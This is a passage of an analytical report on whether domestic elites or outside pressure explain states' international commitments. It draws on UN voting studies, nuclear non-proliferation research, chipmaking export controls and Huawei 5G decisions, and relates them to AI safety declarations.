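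Governments had some grounds to expect such gains. Carter and Stone (2014), in *Democracy and Multilateralism*, note that American law since 1985 has required the State Department to identify important UN votes and has stipulated that aid should reflect how states vote on them. Donors also seem to treat new leaders differently from established ones. Rommel and Schaudt found that deviations in foreign policy alignment strongly affect aid when either the donor or the recipient has changed leaders, but hardly matter for it otherwise.

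This complicates the usual comparison of governments before and after an election, which assumes that outside conditions stayed the same while the leader changed. Donors may offer or withhold more at that moment, so the benefit to supporters and the outside reward in the earlier inequality may change together. A new government that signs an AI declaration might share the declaration's aims, or might want to impress a donor that is deciding how to treat it. The same leader might not have signed under steadier conditions.

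Dreher and Jensen's inference is not conclusive, however, because key votes may concern subjects on which leaders have stronger or more varied opinions. In that case, new beliefs would also produce the largest changes on those votes. Their study also covers changes of leader in general, whereas Mattes and her colleagues isolate changes in the groups that support the leader. A successor from the same party who wants more aid would count in the first study but not in the second. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. New supporters bring new policies, and any new leader may also have a reason to please the US government on the votes it watches.

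### Why democracies change less

Democracies replace their leaders often, which led Alexis de Tocqueville and others to fear that they would be unreliable partners. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, tested this on alliances, UN votes, economic sanctions and trade. New leaders whose supporters differed from their predecessors' were associated with more change in all four areas. For sanctions, Mattes adds, the pattern appears only after removing the United States, an unusually steady user of them. Democracies were at least as consistent as non-democracies in every area except trade, where both kinds of government were more likely to change policy after such a transition.

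Leeds and Mattes give two reasons for democratic continuity, the first of which is that successive leaders share supporters. A leader who needs half the voters will probably rely on many people who also backed the predecessor, while a leader who needs 5% of the population may rely on none of them. If coalitions were drawn at random, half of the first leader's supporters would have belonged to the old coalition, compared with one in twenty of the second leader's. The overlap can be much smaller in a real two-party system, but parties that compete for the same undecided voters still have a reason to adopt similar policies. Mattes attributes Biden's continuation of much of Trump's trade policy partly to their competition for blue-collar workers.

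The other reason is that more people can obstruct a leader who wants change. Trump criticised NATO throughout his first term, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it and the United States never left. When he wanted to lift sanctions on Russia, Congress stopped him. In South Africa, a court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval. Officials can also slow a leader down without a formal veto. Rodrigo Duterte announced that the Philippines would move away from the United States and towards China, but this mostly did not happen, partly because the alliance was deeply embedded in the bureaucracy.

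Formal vetoes can't explain the whole pattern. A government can change a UN vote without asking parliament, yet Mattes and colleagues found that democratic institutions promote consistency in UN voting too. Overlap between successive leaders' supporters and the habits of foreign ministries are more likely causes. The same is probably true of AI summit texts, which heads of government can usually endorse on their own authority.

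The four policy areas differ in how strongly they divide society, how much control the leader has over the decision and whether international law binds the state. These differences give some guidance about AI, although none of the four areas is technology regulation. A summit declaration resembles a UN vote because it is non-binding, controlled by the executive and little noticed by most voters. A binding rule on licensing AI models or exporting chips would be more like trade policy, because identifiable firms and workers would gain or lose from it. On this reasoning, successive elected governments should differ less over declarations than over binding rules, which is consistent with the inequality's implications for vague and exact texts.

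That inference rests on data that end in 2018, and Mattes worries that polarisation could weaken both sources of continuity. If few voters remain in the middle, rival parties have less reason to agree. Some leaders may also reverse a policy simply because their opponents adopted it. Rice University's *New Rice book* quotes Leeds as suggesting that Brexit and Trump's changes to foreign policy may be exceptions to the pattern. These possible exceptions include the United States, where companies build many of the leading AI models, so the average across democracies may be a poor guide to the country that matters most for AI.

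### Does outside pressure cancel the effect of new leaders?

Even if new leaders want change, their circumstances may not permit it. DiLorenzo and Rooney (2020) tested this objection directly in *International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency in the United Nations General Assembly*. Earlier studies had mostly examined whether domestic institutions, such as democracy, limit the effect of turnover. DiLorenzo and Rooney examined whether three sets of international conditions limit it, all of which other scholars had expected to overwhelm domestic politics.

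One factor is the security environment, such as a dangerous rival or reliance on an ally for defence. Another is socialisation, the process by which states absorb the norms of the international groups they belong to. New leaders inherit officials and commitments shaped by this membership, and may come to see certain positions as normal for a country like theirs. The third is economic dependence, which Hirschman described as a source of influence.

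The test uses an interaction term, a standard way to ask whether the effect of one thing depends on another. In simplified form, the model is

change in votes = a + bT + cE + d(T × E),

where T is 1 if a new domestic coalition has taken power and 0 if not, and E measures an outside constraint from 0 (none) to 1 (severe). The effect of turnover is then b + dE. If outside conditions cancel domestic politics, d must be negative and about as large as b, so that the sum is near zero when E is 1. If d is zero, turnover has the same effect in every kind of state.

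In a hypothetical comparison, an unconstrained state changes 10% of its votes in a normal year and 14% after a new coalition takes over.

| Type of state | Votes changed, same coalition | Votes changed, new coalition | Effect of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside constraint | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Severe constraint that acts separately from turnover | 6% | 10% | 4 points |
| Severe constraint that cancels turnover | 6% | 6% | None |

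DiLorenzo and Rooney's results look more like the second row than the third. Many of the international factors were associated with more consistent voting, so outside conditions did matter. But they call the effect of domestic change "remarkably resilient" and found only limited evidence that it weakened as constraints increased. Their finding rules out neither explanation, but it counts against the stronger claim that a government under enough outside constraint will behave like its predecessor whoever its supporters are.

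That result matters for this report's dispute, but it deserves some scrutiny before anyone applies it to AI. Estimates of interactions are usually less precise than estimates of simple effects, because they rely on the smaller number of cases in which both things happen together. Finding only limited evidence that constraints weaken the effect of turnover is therefore not the same as finding evidence that they don't.

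A more serious concern is that a patron cares about only some votes. Suppose a patron watches ten of the 80 votes in a session. A new government changes 20% of its votes on the other 70, but does not dare change any of the ten. It has then changed 14 of 80 votes, or 17.5%, which is close to the 20% we would see if an unconstrained government changed its votes at the same rate across the whole session. Yet pressure decided all ten votes that mattered to the patron. Dreher and Jensen's contrast between key votes and the rest gives this concern some empirical support. An average over the whole agenda is good evidence about routine diplomacy, but it could easily miss pressure over a single AI text on which Washington or Beijing has strong views.

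Measures of consistency also don't record the direction of a change, so a state that switches towards its patron counts the same as one that switches away. If new leaders sometimes change votes in return for aid, part of the turnover effect is a result of pressure. To check this, researchers would need to compare the direction of the change with the earlier views of the new leader's supporters and with the patron's demands.

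Finally, outside conditions may influence who becomes leader. Parties in a heavily dependent state may avoid candidates who would antagonise its patron, and voters may reject them. The leaders who reach office would then differ only on matters that the patron tolerates. Their votes would still change after an election, and the model would show a sizeable effect of domestic politics, even though outside pressure had already narrowed the range of choices.

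None of this shows that the pressure explanation is right, because its defenders still have to show that the hidden pressure exists. The effect of leadership turnover persists under three quite different kinds of constraint, which is hard to explain if elites merely react to their surroundings. The most reasonable reading is that new governments keep real freedom over most of what they vote on, and that the study does not show how much they keep when a great power insists.

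Sudden shocks affect policy differently from steady constraints. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Scholz promised to supply weapons to Ukraine and raise German defence spending to 2% of national income, a much larger change than the one that followed his election. Mattes calls this a major shift caused by an international event, but adds that Germany was slow to carry it out and that domestic constraints were still visible. A major AI accident could have a similar effect on governments that had shown no interest in binding rules.

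### Votes that nobody at home decided

*Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, by Brazys and Panke, traces changes in votes to how rich a state is and how much aid it receives. They followed 154 recurring issues from the 1999/2000 session to the 2009/10 session and recorded a shift whenever a state voted differently from the last time. They counted 19,698 shifts, on roughly 10% of the votes. The United States shifted about five times in a typical session, and India and China three times each. The Republic of the Congo averaged almost 25 shifts, and Vanuatu and Tuvalu more than 30.

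Income made by far the largest difference. A country with an income of about $150 per person had an estimated 18.5% chance of shifting on any given vote, nearly seven times the chance for the richest countries. Political freedom mattered less, with the chance rising from just over 7% in the most democratic states to nearly 10% in the most autocratic. Regime change did little to increase shifts and in some models seemed to reduce them.

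Brazys and Panke base their explanation for the income effect on more than 60 interviews with diplomats in New York and on leaked American cables. Poor states' foreign ministries often lack the staff to prepare a position on every resolution, so instructions arrive late or not at all. A diplomat may then vote by personal judgement or miss the vote. One interviewee said that in small missions "sometimes delegates here write their own instructions", which makes good personal relations more effective than a formal approach to the government at home.

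Neither elite choice nor geopolitical pressure describes such a vote well. The leader and ministers may not know it took place, and the diplomat who cast it may have followed a colleague's advice without any promise or threat. Replacing one ambassador with another who holds different opinions could look like a change in foreign policy, even under the same government. This matters for AI because poorer states often have few officials who follow the subject, and some of the members that did not vote on the UN's AI panel may have had no instructions. Absence can have other causes, including unpaid UN dues and a wish to avoid taking sides, so the absences should not all be read as indifference or all as strategy.

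Aid dependence made no significant difference across all shifts. Brazys and Panke then separated a state's first shift on an issue from later ones, reasoning that a single shift often follows a change in the text, while repeated shifts suggest that outside pressure varies from year to year. States with more aid were less likely to shift for the first time but more likely to shift again. The probability of a repeated shift was roughly 8% higher in states where aid was about 10% of national income than in states that received none, and about 25% higher where aid was 30%.

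That pattern fits vote-buying but is not strong proof of it. Brazys and Panke proposed the test of repeated shifts after their original hypothesis about aid failed, and they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of payments. The effect is also small compared with that of income. A state without firm positions would also shift back and forth more often, and controlling for income may not fully account for how few diplomats it has.

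DiLorenzo and Rooney found that turnover matters, while Brazys and Panke found little sign that it does. The two findings may be compatible, because Brazys and Panke measured regime change, such as a revolution, which is much rarer than the arrival of a new domestic coalition. An ordinary election that brings in a government with different supporters could change votes without affecting Brazys and Panke's result.

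The findings also conflict on outside ties. DiLorenzo and Rooney associated many international factors with steadier voting, while Brazys and Panke associated aid with repeated changes. Both can be true if the number of patrons matters. A state that depends on one power has a reason to keep the same position for as long as that power does, while a state with several donors may satisfy one this year and another the next. This fits the diplomats' accounts of several donors competing for a recipient's support. Steinwand (2024), in *Shifting political influence?*, similarly argues that states owing more to China than to the West start out closer to Chinese positions at the UN, but that a debt crisis should move them towards the West. For AI diplomacy, it may therefore be more useful to know whose help a government needs when it makes the decision than how dependent it is overall.

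Brazys and Panke also found cases in which the text explained the change. In 2011 the EU's members negotiated softer language in a resolution on racism, and all of them then abstained. The United States was once the only state to vote against a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms. The next year, the sponsors accepted two American edits, and the United States voted in favour and co-sponsored it. A leaked cable from 2009 describes the second vote, so Barack Obama had probably replaced George W. Bush between the two. If so, both the president and the text had changed, as could happen in an AI negotiation, and the vote alone can't show whether either change would have been enough.

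The data are also weak because Brazys and Panke matched resolutions by title, so an amended resolution counts as the same item. Studies that rely on ideal points can handle identical texts better, but they place every subject on one line. The General Assembly votes repeatedly on Palestine, human rights, nuclear weapons and development, and rarely on technology, so a government's place on that line is weak evidence of whether it wants mandatory tests for AI models. Most of the votes also put little burden on a government, since the resolutions are not binding and nobody has to change a law or restrain a company. Leaders may feel free to change their votes for that reason, and could lose that freedom if a commitment became more demanding. It is equally possible that leaders' supporters would care more about a demanding commitment and push harder for change, as the results on trade suggest.

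### What surveys of elites add

Unlike voting records, surveys can measure what elites want before they make a decision. Lisa Dellmuth and her co-authors compared surveys of elites and citizens in several countries and found that elites generally had more confidence in international organisations. Leaders may therefore be more willing than their voters to give an international body a role in AI, and may hesitate mainly because they expect voters to object. But this gap doesn't show that rival elites differ from each other. If the governing party and the opposition both trusted the UN more than the public did, replacing one with the other might not change the state's willingness to join AI safety commitments.

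Joshua Kertzer compared existing experiments on elites and ordinary people to see whether the two groups respond similarly to information and incentives. He concluded that scholars tend to exaggerate the differences. He also found that much of the gap in attitudes came from elites' characteristics, such as education, and less of it from special expertise. These findings make experiments on the public somewhat more useful for predicting how officials would react to, say, an ally's endorsement of an AI text. The two groups still aren't interchangeable, because officials making a real decision face party discipline and foreign lobbying that are absent from a survey.

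There seems to be no survey from 2025 or 2026 that put the same questions about international AI rules to legislators or officials in several countries. A useful survey would show members of governing and opposition parties different versions of a draft agreement, randomly varying how precise its duties were, whether the United States or China had endorsed it, and whether signing would affect access to chips. If party members disagreed about the draft regardless of what the great powers did, that would favour the elite-centred explanation. If their answers converged once access to chips was at stake, that would favour the geopolitical explanation, at least where states depend on others for chips.

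## Nuclear treaties and export controls

Most UN votes cost a government little. Giving up nuclear weapons can cost it a great deal, and scholars have studied that decision more closely than any other case of states accepting limits on a strategic technology. The main agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes it as a bargain between five recognised nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. The five promised to work towards disarmament and to help the others acquire peaceful nuclear technology, while the others promised never to seek nuclear weapons. Argentine critics called this "the disarmament of the disarmed". Members must also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. By 2021 only North Korea had withdrawn, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited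 The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

Most treaty members could easily promise not to build nuclear weapons because they had no weapons programme to give up. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) lists only 16 countries that actively tried to build them between 1945 and 2000. The useful cases are therefore the few governments that wanted a bomb, or at least the option of one. Researchers disagree about why some of them changed their minds.

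### Supporters, beliefs and former rebels

Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, argues that security threats don't fully explain nuclear policy, because the threats facing many would-be nuclear powers stayed much the same for thirty years while their policies changed. Solingen attributes the changes to the coalitions behind their leaders. Exporters, large banks and skilled professionals need foreign markets and credit, so a leader who relies on them has a reason to avoid a weapons programme that could bring penalties. Firms that compete with imports, state employees and nationalist or religious movements have less to lose from isolation. Economic reformers also disliked nuclear programmes because the programmes supported the state industries and bureaucracies that reformers wanted to shrink.

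Solingen compares governments in South Asia, the Korean peninsula, the Middle East and South America. Egypt began to open its economy in 1974, and that year it joined the shah's Iran in proposing a nuclear-weapon-free zone for the Middle East. Iran stopped promoting the zone after its 1979 revolution. The timing fits Solingen's theory, but the revolution also ended Iran's alliance with the United States, so Iran's external situation changed along with its rulers.

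India offers a better test because Solingen recorded the BJP's preferences before it took office. In 1994 the Hindu nationalist party was in opposition and wanted to ban foreign loans, investments and imports, and to build nuclear weapons. It came to power in March 1998, and India tested nuclear weapons that May. This is fairly strong evidence that who governed mattered, although India had also tested a device in 1974 under a different party. But the BJP then continued to open the economy, so its nuclear policy fits its earlier promises better than it fits Solingen's theory. Solingen claims only a probabilistic relationship, which one such case doesn't refute.

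Jacques Hymans puts more weight on what leaders believe about their nation. Leaders he calls "oppositional nationalists" fear a foreign adversary and are proud of their country's ability to stand up to it. The fear makes a bomb seem necessary, and the pride makes it seem achievable. Hymans studied leaders of Argentina, Australia, France and India and inferred their beliefs partly from their speeches. That method suits this report's question because a researcher can read the speeches without knowing what the leader later decided. However, four countries are a small basis for a general claim.

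Fuhrmann and Horowitz tested a simpler characteristic, whether a leader had once taken part in a rebellion, on far more leaders. They argue that former rebels value national independence highly, distrust foreign protection and accept more risk. Using yearly data on 1,322 leaders from 1945 to 2000, they estimated how a rebel past affected the chance that a leader was trying to build nuclear weapons. They controlled for borders, alliances, wealth, trade, civil war, democracy and NPT membership. Former rebels had a predicted chance of nearly 25% in a given year, compared with about 4% for other leaders in identical circumstances.

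Those percentages are higher than the usual rates because Fuhrmann and Horowitz calculated them for leaders who had not yet spent a year in office without a weapons programme. In the raw data for the 1980s, the rates were 8.42% for former rebels and 2.15% for other leaders. The definition of a rebel is also broad. It includes Mao Zedong, but also Charles de Gaulle, who fought the German occupation of France in uniform, and the South Korean general Park Chung-hee, who took power in a coup.

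More seriously, the study may not measure the effect of individual leaders at all. Of the 41 leaders who pursued nuclear weapons, seven governed France and seven Yugoslavia. All 14 count as former rebels, because the wartime resistance dominated politics in both countries, and most of them inherited a programme from a predecessor. A French prime minister without a resistance record might well have continued the programme too. Fuhrmann and Horowitz anticipated this kind of objection, and their result held when they counted only decisions to start a programme. It also held when they compared leaders of the same country with each other, though that comparison used only 621 of the 6,949 observations. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) later described a rebel past as one important factor among several.

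In one of their additional tests, alliances with nuclear powers appeared to deter leaders without rebel experience from seeking nuclear weapons, but not former rebels. If that is right, the effect of a foreign guarantee depends on the leader, and averaging across all leaders would underestimate its effect on those willing to rely on it.

### What the great powers could do about it

Rebecca Davis Gibbons attributes much of the NPT's membership to American effort. In her account, states with close ties to the American-led order tend to join nuclear agreements with little persuasion, while the United States has to work harder to bring in the others, using inducements or threats. But close ties did not guarantee quick ratification. Japan, which relied on American protection, signed the NPT in 1970 and ratified it only in 1976.

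Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Leaders have been able to anticipate sanctions since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible. Those whose countries depend heavily on American trade and protection never start a programme, while those who do start one expect to withstand the sanctions. States under sanctions have therefore usually continued their programmes, and looking only at these cases understates the effect of pressure.

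Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons, and 15 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters those 15. The other five go ahead and face sanctions, and one of them gives up. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed would give a success rate of one in five, although the threat and the sanctions together stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

Miller tested the argument on countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that sanctions deterred new programmes but did not halt existing ones. If pressure works best when nobody has to apply it, researchers studying AI commitments can infer little from the absence of a recorded threat. But they can still test for pressure, because states that depend more on the patron should show more restraint, and the difference should grow once the threat becomes credible.

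Miller and Solingen agree that the governments that have pursued nuclear weapons in recent decades were mostly inward-looking, but they disagree about why. Solingen argues that outward-looking leaders see little value in a bomb, for domestic as well as international reasons. Miller argues that they might like one but fear American punishment. Solingen objects that pressure from Washington and Moscow was constant and so can't explain why some states gave way and others didn't. By Miller's dating, the American threat was not always credible, which partly answers that objection. Comparing outward-looking governments before and after the late 1970s would help test the two accounts. If they avoided the bomb at the same rate in both periods, Solingen's domestic reasons would look stronger.

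Tests using existing measures of openness are inconclusive. In Fuhrmann and Horowitz's main model, countries that traded more were only slightly less likely to pursue the bomb, and the estimate was not statistically significant. Trade as a share of the economy is also a crude measure of what either scholar means by openness, because a small country may trade heavily under a leader whose supporters resent it.

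Foreign help with nuclear technology gives a state expertise it could use for a bomb, but it also gives the supplier something to withhold. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian nuclear programmes make states more vulnerable to sanctions. Yet Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that a rise from two to six civilian cooperation agreements more than doubled the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons. American AI chips may similarly add to the buyer's capabilities while giving the United States leverage over it.

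American pressure might have achieved less had the Soviet Union worked against it. Reviewing Miller's later book on American policy in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Andrew Coe restates an argument he had made with Jane Vaynman that the two superpowers colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In their account, each would have liked its own friends to have the bomb, but neither could arm its friends without the other doing the same.

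Suppose, using invented numbers, that a superpower gains 2 when its ally gets the bomb but loses 1 because the ally needs its protection less. It loses 2 when its rival's ally gets the bomb.

- If neither superpower allows it, both score 0.
- If only one does, that superpower scores 1 and its rival scores −2.
- If both do, each scores 1 − 2 = −1.

Each superpower is tempted to exempt its own friends, but both are better off if neither does, so they have a reason to enforce the same rule on everyone as long as each can see whether the other is complying. Coe cites President John F. Kennedy's worry that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with nuclear weapons. Miller gives more weight to American fears, after China's test in 1964 and India's in 1974, that each new nuclear power would prompt others to follow. Coe doubts the danger was so large, since the United States stopped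 most other states from getting the bomb even after several had it.

Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that secondary states have the least freedom when rival great powers want the same restraint, because a state refused help by one cannot turn to the other. The United States and China have both endorsed a vague declaration on AI, but this falls far short of jointly denying technology to their own partners. American leverage may also be weaker now than in the period Miller studied. *The End of Inhibition?* (Bell et al., 2023) argues that domestic polarisation and a less favourable balance of power are eroding the United States' ability to prevent proliferation.

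### Argentina and Brazil compared with South Korea

Argentina and Brazil refused for decades to join the NPT. In November 1990 they jointly renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to inspect each other's facilities. Neither faced much outside danger. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016), which explains proliferation in terms of security, quotes Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." The lack of threats helps explain why neither country built a bomb, but not why they gave up the option in 1990.

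Solingen attributes Argentina and Brazil's acceptance of nuclear inspections to their new presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor de Mello, who were committed to opening their economies. Menem's director of planning took over a nuclear programme that the navy had controlled for more than 35 years, and set out to privatise it. Collor closed suspected test sites. Democracy alone does not account for the timing, because military rulers had begun modest nuclear cooperation in 1980, and the first elected presidents after them made no breakthrough on either economic reform or nuclear inspections.

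There were also outside incentives, since states that refused full inspections had found it harder to obtain foreign technology and investment since the 1970s. Governments before 1990 accepted those penalties, while Menem and Collor had supporters who badly needed foreign capital. The outside reward may therefore have stayed about the same but become more valuable to the leaders. The Cold War also ended in these years, so outside conditions did change somewhat, but the change of economic strategy is probably the better explanation.

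Brazil's record also shows how much a state's conduct can differ from its agreements. Fuhrmann and Horowitz count Brazil as pursuing nuclear weapons from 1975 to 1990, under four presidents, one of whom signed the 1980 agreements with Argentina. Parts of the military ran a "parallel program" with weapons applications during the 1980s. After Collor resigned in 1992, his successor, Itamar Franco, courted nationalists and the armed forces. He was less sympathetic to the inspection agreement but did not undo it. The lower house approved the inspections late in 1993, under heavy pressure from the foreign and economic ministries.

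South Korea changed its nuclear policy under a single leader, Park, who remained in power until 1979. He pursued nuclear weapons from 1970 to 1975, at a time when the United States was withdrawing about 20,000 troops and South Koreans had reason to doubt its protection. His government arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to block finance for a nuclear power station and warned that the wider relationship was at risk. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and cancelled the plant purchase in January 1976.

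By the tests set out earlier, this is a clear case of pressure, because the government stayed in place, its patron made a specific threat, and the policy changed. It also counts against the idea that former rebels ignore their allies, since Park was a former rebel by Fuhrmann and Horowitz's definition. But his government depended on American troops and had built its economic strategy on exports, so Solingen would expect it to be unusually receptive to such a threat. North Korea's leader at the time had no comparable trade or protection from Washington to lose.

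Taiwan is a harder case for both sides. Miller cites Taiwan and South Korea as cases of American pressure. Solingen points out that the American commitment to Taiwan became doubtful once Washington recognised Beijing and ended its mutual defence treaty with Taiwan. If protection alone had kept Taiwan from building a bomb, losing that protection should have revived the programme. Taiwan did resume sensitive work in the 1980s, but American officials intervened in 1988 and still had enough influence to close it down.

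### Does joining the treaty change what states do?

Even when pressure or a new government brings a state into the NPT, the treaty itself may not affect whether that state seeks nuclear weapons. Governments that don't want nuclear weapons have good reason to join, so members would show more restraint than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 want nuclear weapons. Each of those 20 has a 10% chance of pursuing them in a given year, and each of the other 80 has a 1% chance. Joining a treaty does not affect either probability.

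| | States that want the bomb | States that don't | Expected number pursuing it in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 | 75 | 1.25 | 1.6% |
| Non-members | 15 | 5 | 1.55 | 7.8% |

Non-members are about five times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons, although the treaty does nothing at all in this example.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains how Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove selection bias. They estimated each state's probability of ratifying the treaty, then compared similar states inside and outside it. They put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Of 13 earlier statistical studies they reviewed, six linked membership with less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

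Matching similar states is an improvement, but it works only for differences researchers can see. A government that secretly wants a bomb will try to look like one that doesn't. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls theirs the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that statistics may be unable to settle the question because nobody can assign treaty membership at random. The best estimate therefore favours a large effect, but we can't rule out that much of it reflects what governments already wanted.

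A government may join a nuclear treaty because it has no interest in nuclear weapons, and a later government may want them but find that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. Joining was an elite choice, but for the successor the treaty is an outside constraint. Membership can also matter as an accurate record of intent. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments look at a violator's other nuclear commitments when they decide whether to punish it, because these reveal its preferences and the likely success of enforcement. If so, signing influences other states even if it doesn't restrain the signatory.

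### Export controls and the machines that make chips

Export controls limit what a state's companies can sell abroad. They burden identifiable firms, often to prevent a danger in another country, so governments have commercial reasons to avoid them. They also require customs officers, licensing staff and engineers who can recognise a sensitive product. Douglas Stinnett and his co-authors studied why states adopt controls on goods useful for weapons of mass destruction. They considered strategic and commercial motives as well as this administrative capacity, and gave capacity considerable weight. A state may therefore lack controls because it cannot run them, rather than because its leaders refuse or its patron is indifferent.

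The Netherlands and Japan had the capacity to control chipmaking exports, since both had long experience of export licensing and companies that were essential to making advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, then pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow. Without their cooperation, Chinese factories could have replaced some American equipment with Dutch or Japanese machines.

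The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list, effective July. In September, the Netherlands began requiring licences for some of ASML's less advanced but still sophisticated machines. Neither set of rules named China. The Dutch government cited its own security interests, including the risk that its technology would help foreign militaries.

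The timing favours the pressure explanation. Mark Rutte was Dutch prime minister before and during the change, and in 2019 his government had already declined, after American lobbying, to renew a licence to export ASML's most advanced machine to China. A new coalition, which kept only Rutte's old party from the previous one, took office in July 2024 and extended the licensing requirement to more machines that September. A government with largely different supporters thus went further in the same direction, as one would expect under steady outside pressure. However, Dutch parties may simply have agreed about the security risk.

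The United States could also act without Dutch consent. In October 2023 it extended its own rules to some older ASML machines that contained American parts. Refusing to cooperate might therefore not have preserved ASML's sales, and the Dutch government kept some authority over the company by issuing the licences itself. When a patron can impose a restriction alone, its ally can decide only who administers it and perhaps how strictly.

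The chip decisions were also very precise commitments, and the governments imposed them on firms with a great deal to lose. Precise texts should usually give domestic preferences more influence, as the earlier inequality showed, but here the outside incentives seem to have been large enough to bring reluctant and willing politicians to the same position. The Dutch and Japanese cases are therefore a reason for caution about AI safety texts, because allies' voting and signing records would probably look different if Washington cared as much about a summit declaration as it did about lithography machines.

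### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear agreements deal with physical material that inspectors can measure. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists the ability to detect a significant violation, the speed of detection and the response as factors in whether such agreements remain viable. AI violations are harder to detect, and to detect quickly, because a trained model can be copied, unlike enriched uranium, and inspectors can see a large data centre from outside without knowing what its chips are computing. Inspectors might count chips or check records of large training runs, but governments have no AI equivalent of the nuclear inspection system.

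A patron state cannot punish a violation it cannot detect, so pressure may secure an ally's signature but have little influence over what the ally does afterwards. Domestic preferences would then matter more to whether a state carries out a commitment than to whether it joins. Export controls are a partial exception, because governments can track a lithography machine, which is large, expensive and made by one company.

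Private firms also have a much larger role in AI than in nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz know of no country that made a sustained effort to build nuclear weapons without its leader's backing, which is why it makes sense to study leaders. Companies decide to train frontier models, usually without asking a head of government, so a leader who sincerely supports an AI safety commitment still has to make them comply. The nuclear studies are most informative about the few governments that could build the dangerous technology themselves, whereas most governments that sign AI texts have no frontier developer to restrain.

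## Huawei, internet and cybercrime rules

Few countries have a company that can supply a whole 5G mobile network, just as few have a frontier AI developer. From about 2018, most governments therefore had to decide whether to let their phone operators buy from Huawei, the Chinese market leader. American officials argued that Beijing could use Huawei equipment for spying or sabotage, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that Washington might share less intelligence with countries that installed it. Such explicit threats are rare in AI diplomacy, so the Huawei dispute may be the best test so far of American pressure over a digital technology.

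### Seventy states and one company

Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei?*, compared the positions that 70 of the world's larger economies held on 15 October 2021. They scored each state, working mostly from news reports.

- **1, full use:** operators use Huawei without apparent restrictions (18 states, including Hungary and the Philippines).
- **2, open approach:** the government leaves the choice to operators, or full use looks likely (23 states, including South Korea and Brazil).
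- **3, considerable restrictions:** the law puts up large barriers, the government has signed a 5G security agreement with Washington, or major operators have chosen other suppliers (23 states, including Germany and India).
- **4, full ban:** six states, including Japan, Britain and Poland.

The third level mixes government and company decisions. Canada scored 3 because its government had delayed for so long that operators excluded Huawei themselves, fearing they would have to replace the equipment later. The government moved to a ban only in May 2022.

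To explain the scores, Christie and colleagues used an ordered logit model. Like the ideal-point model of UN votes, it divides a hidden scale with cut-offs, but here the scale measures hostility to Huawei:

hostility = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u.

Each x is a characteristic of the state, each b is the weight of that characteristic, and u covers everything else. The method uses only the order of the levels, so it does not assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2.

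A coefficient of b multiplies the odds of being above any cut-off by 2.718 to the power b. The coefficient for an alliance or partnership with the United States is 1.048, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. If 20% of non-allies were above a cut-off (odds of 1 to 4), we would expect about 42% of otherwise similar allies to be above it.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Effect on the odds of a more hostile position |
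|---|---|---|
| US alliance or partnership | 1.048 | × 2.9 |
| US troops (logarithm) | 0.283 | × 1.2 for each doubling |
| US share of arms imports | 0.018 | × 1.2 for each 10 percentage points |
| Size of economy (logarithm) | 0.503 | × 1.4 for each doubling |
| Military spending | 0.038 | × 1.5 for each extra $10 billion |
| China's share of imports | −0.082 | × 0.4 for each 10 percentage points |
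| US share of imports | −0.003 | No clear effect |

The conversion in the last column assumes natural logarithms and military spending in billions of dollars. Neither exports to either power nor distance from Beijing made a clear difference. The number of American troops had the most striking effect. States hosting the fewest had a 44% chance of full use and a 2% chance of a full ban, compared with 5% and 25% for the state hosting the most.

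Christie and colleagues conclude that patron-client theory, in which states comply with the power that protects them, explains the pattern best. Their table supports this less firmly than they suggest. They tested each theory in a separate model, so the model with American troops does not control for economic size, and the troops are often in rich countries. The model with economic size and military spending also fits the data better. Its log-likelihood (closer to zero is better) is −106.7 for 70 states, against −111.4 for 68 states in the patron model. Large states may reject Huawei more readily because they can withstand Chinese retaliation.

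The table also gives five cut-off points, although four levels need only three. The coefficients therefore probably come from a six-level version that Christie and colleagues ran as a check, which they say gave much the same results. Going by its standard error, the effect of China's share of imports would be the most certain finding in the study, but Christie and colleagues describe it as weak. Either the standard error or the description is presumably a misprint, and trade with China may matter more than they conclude.

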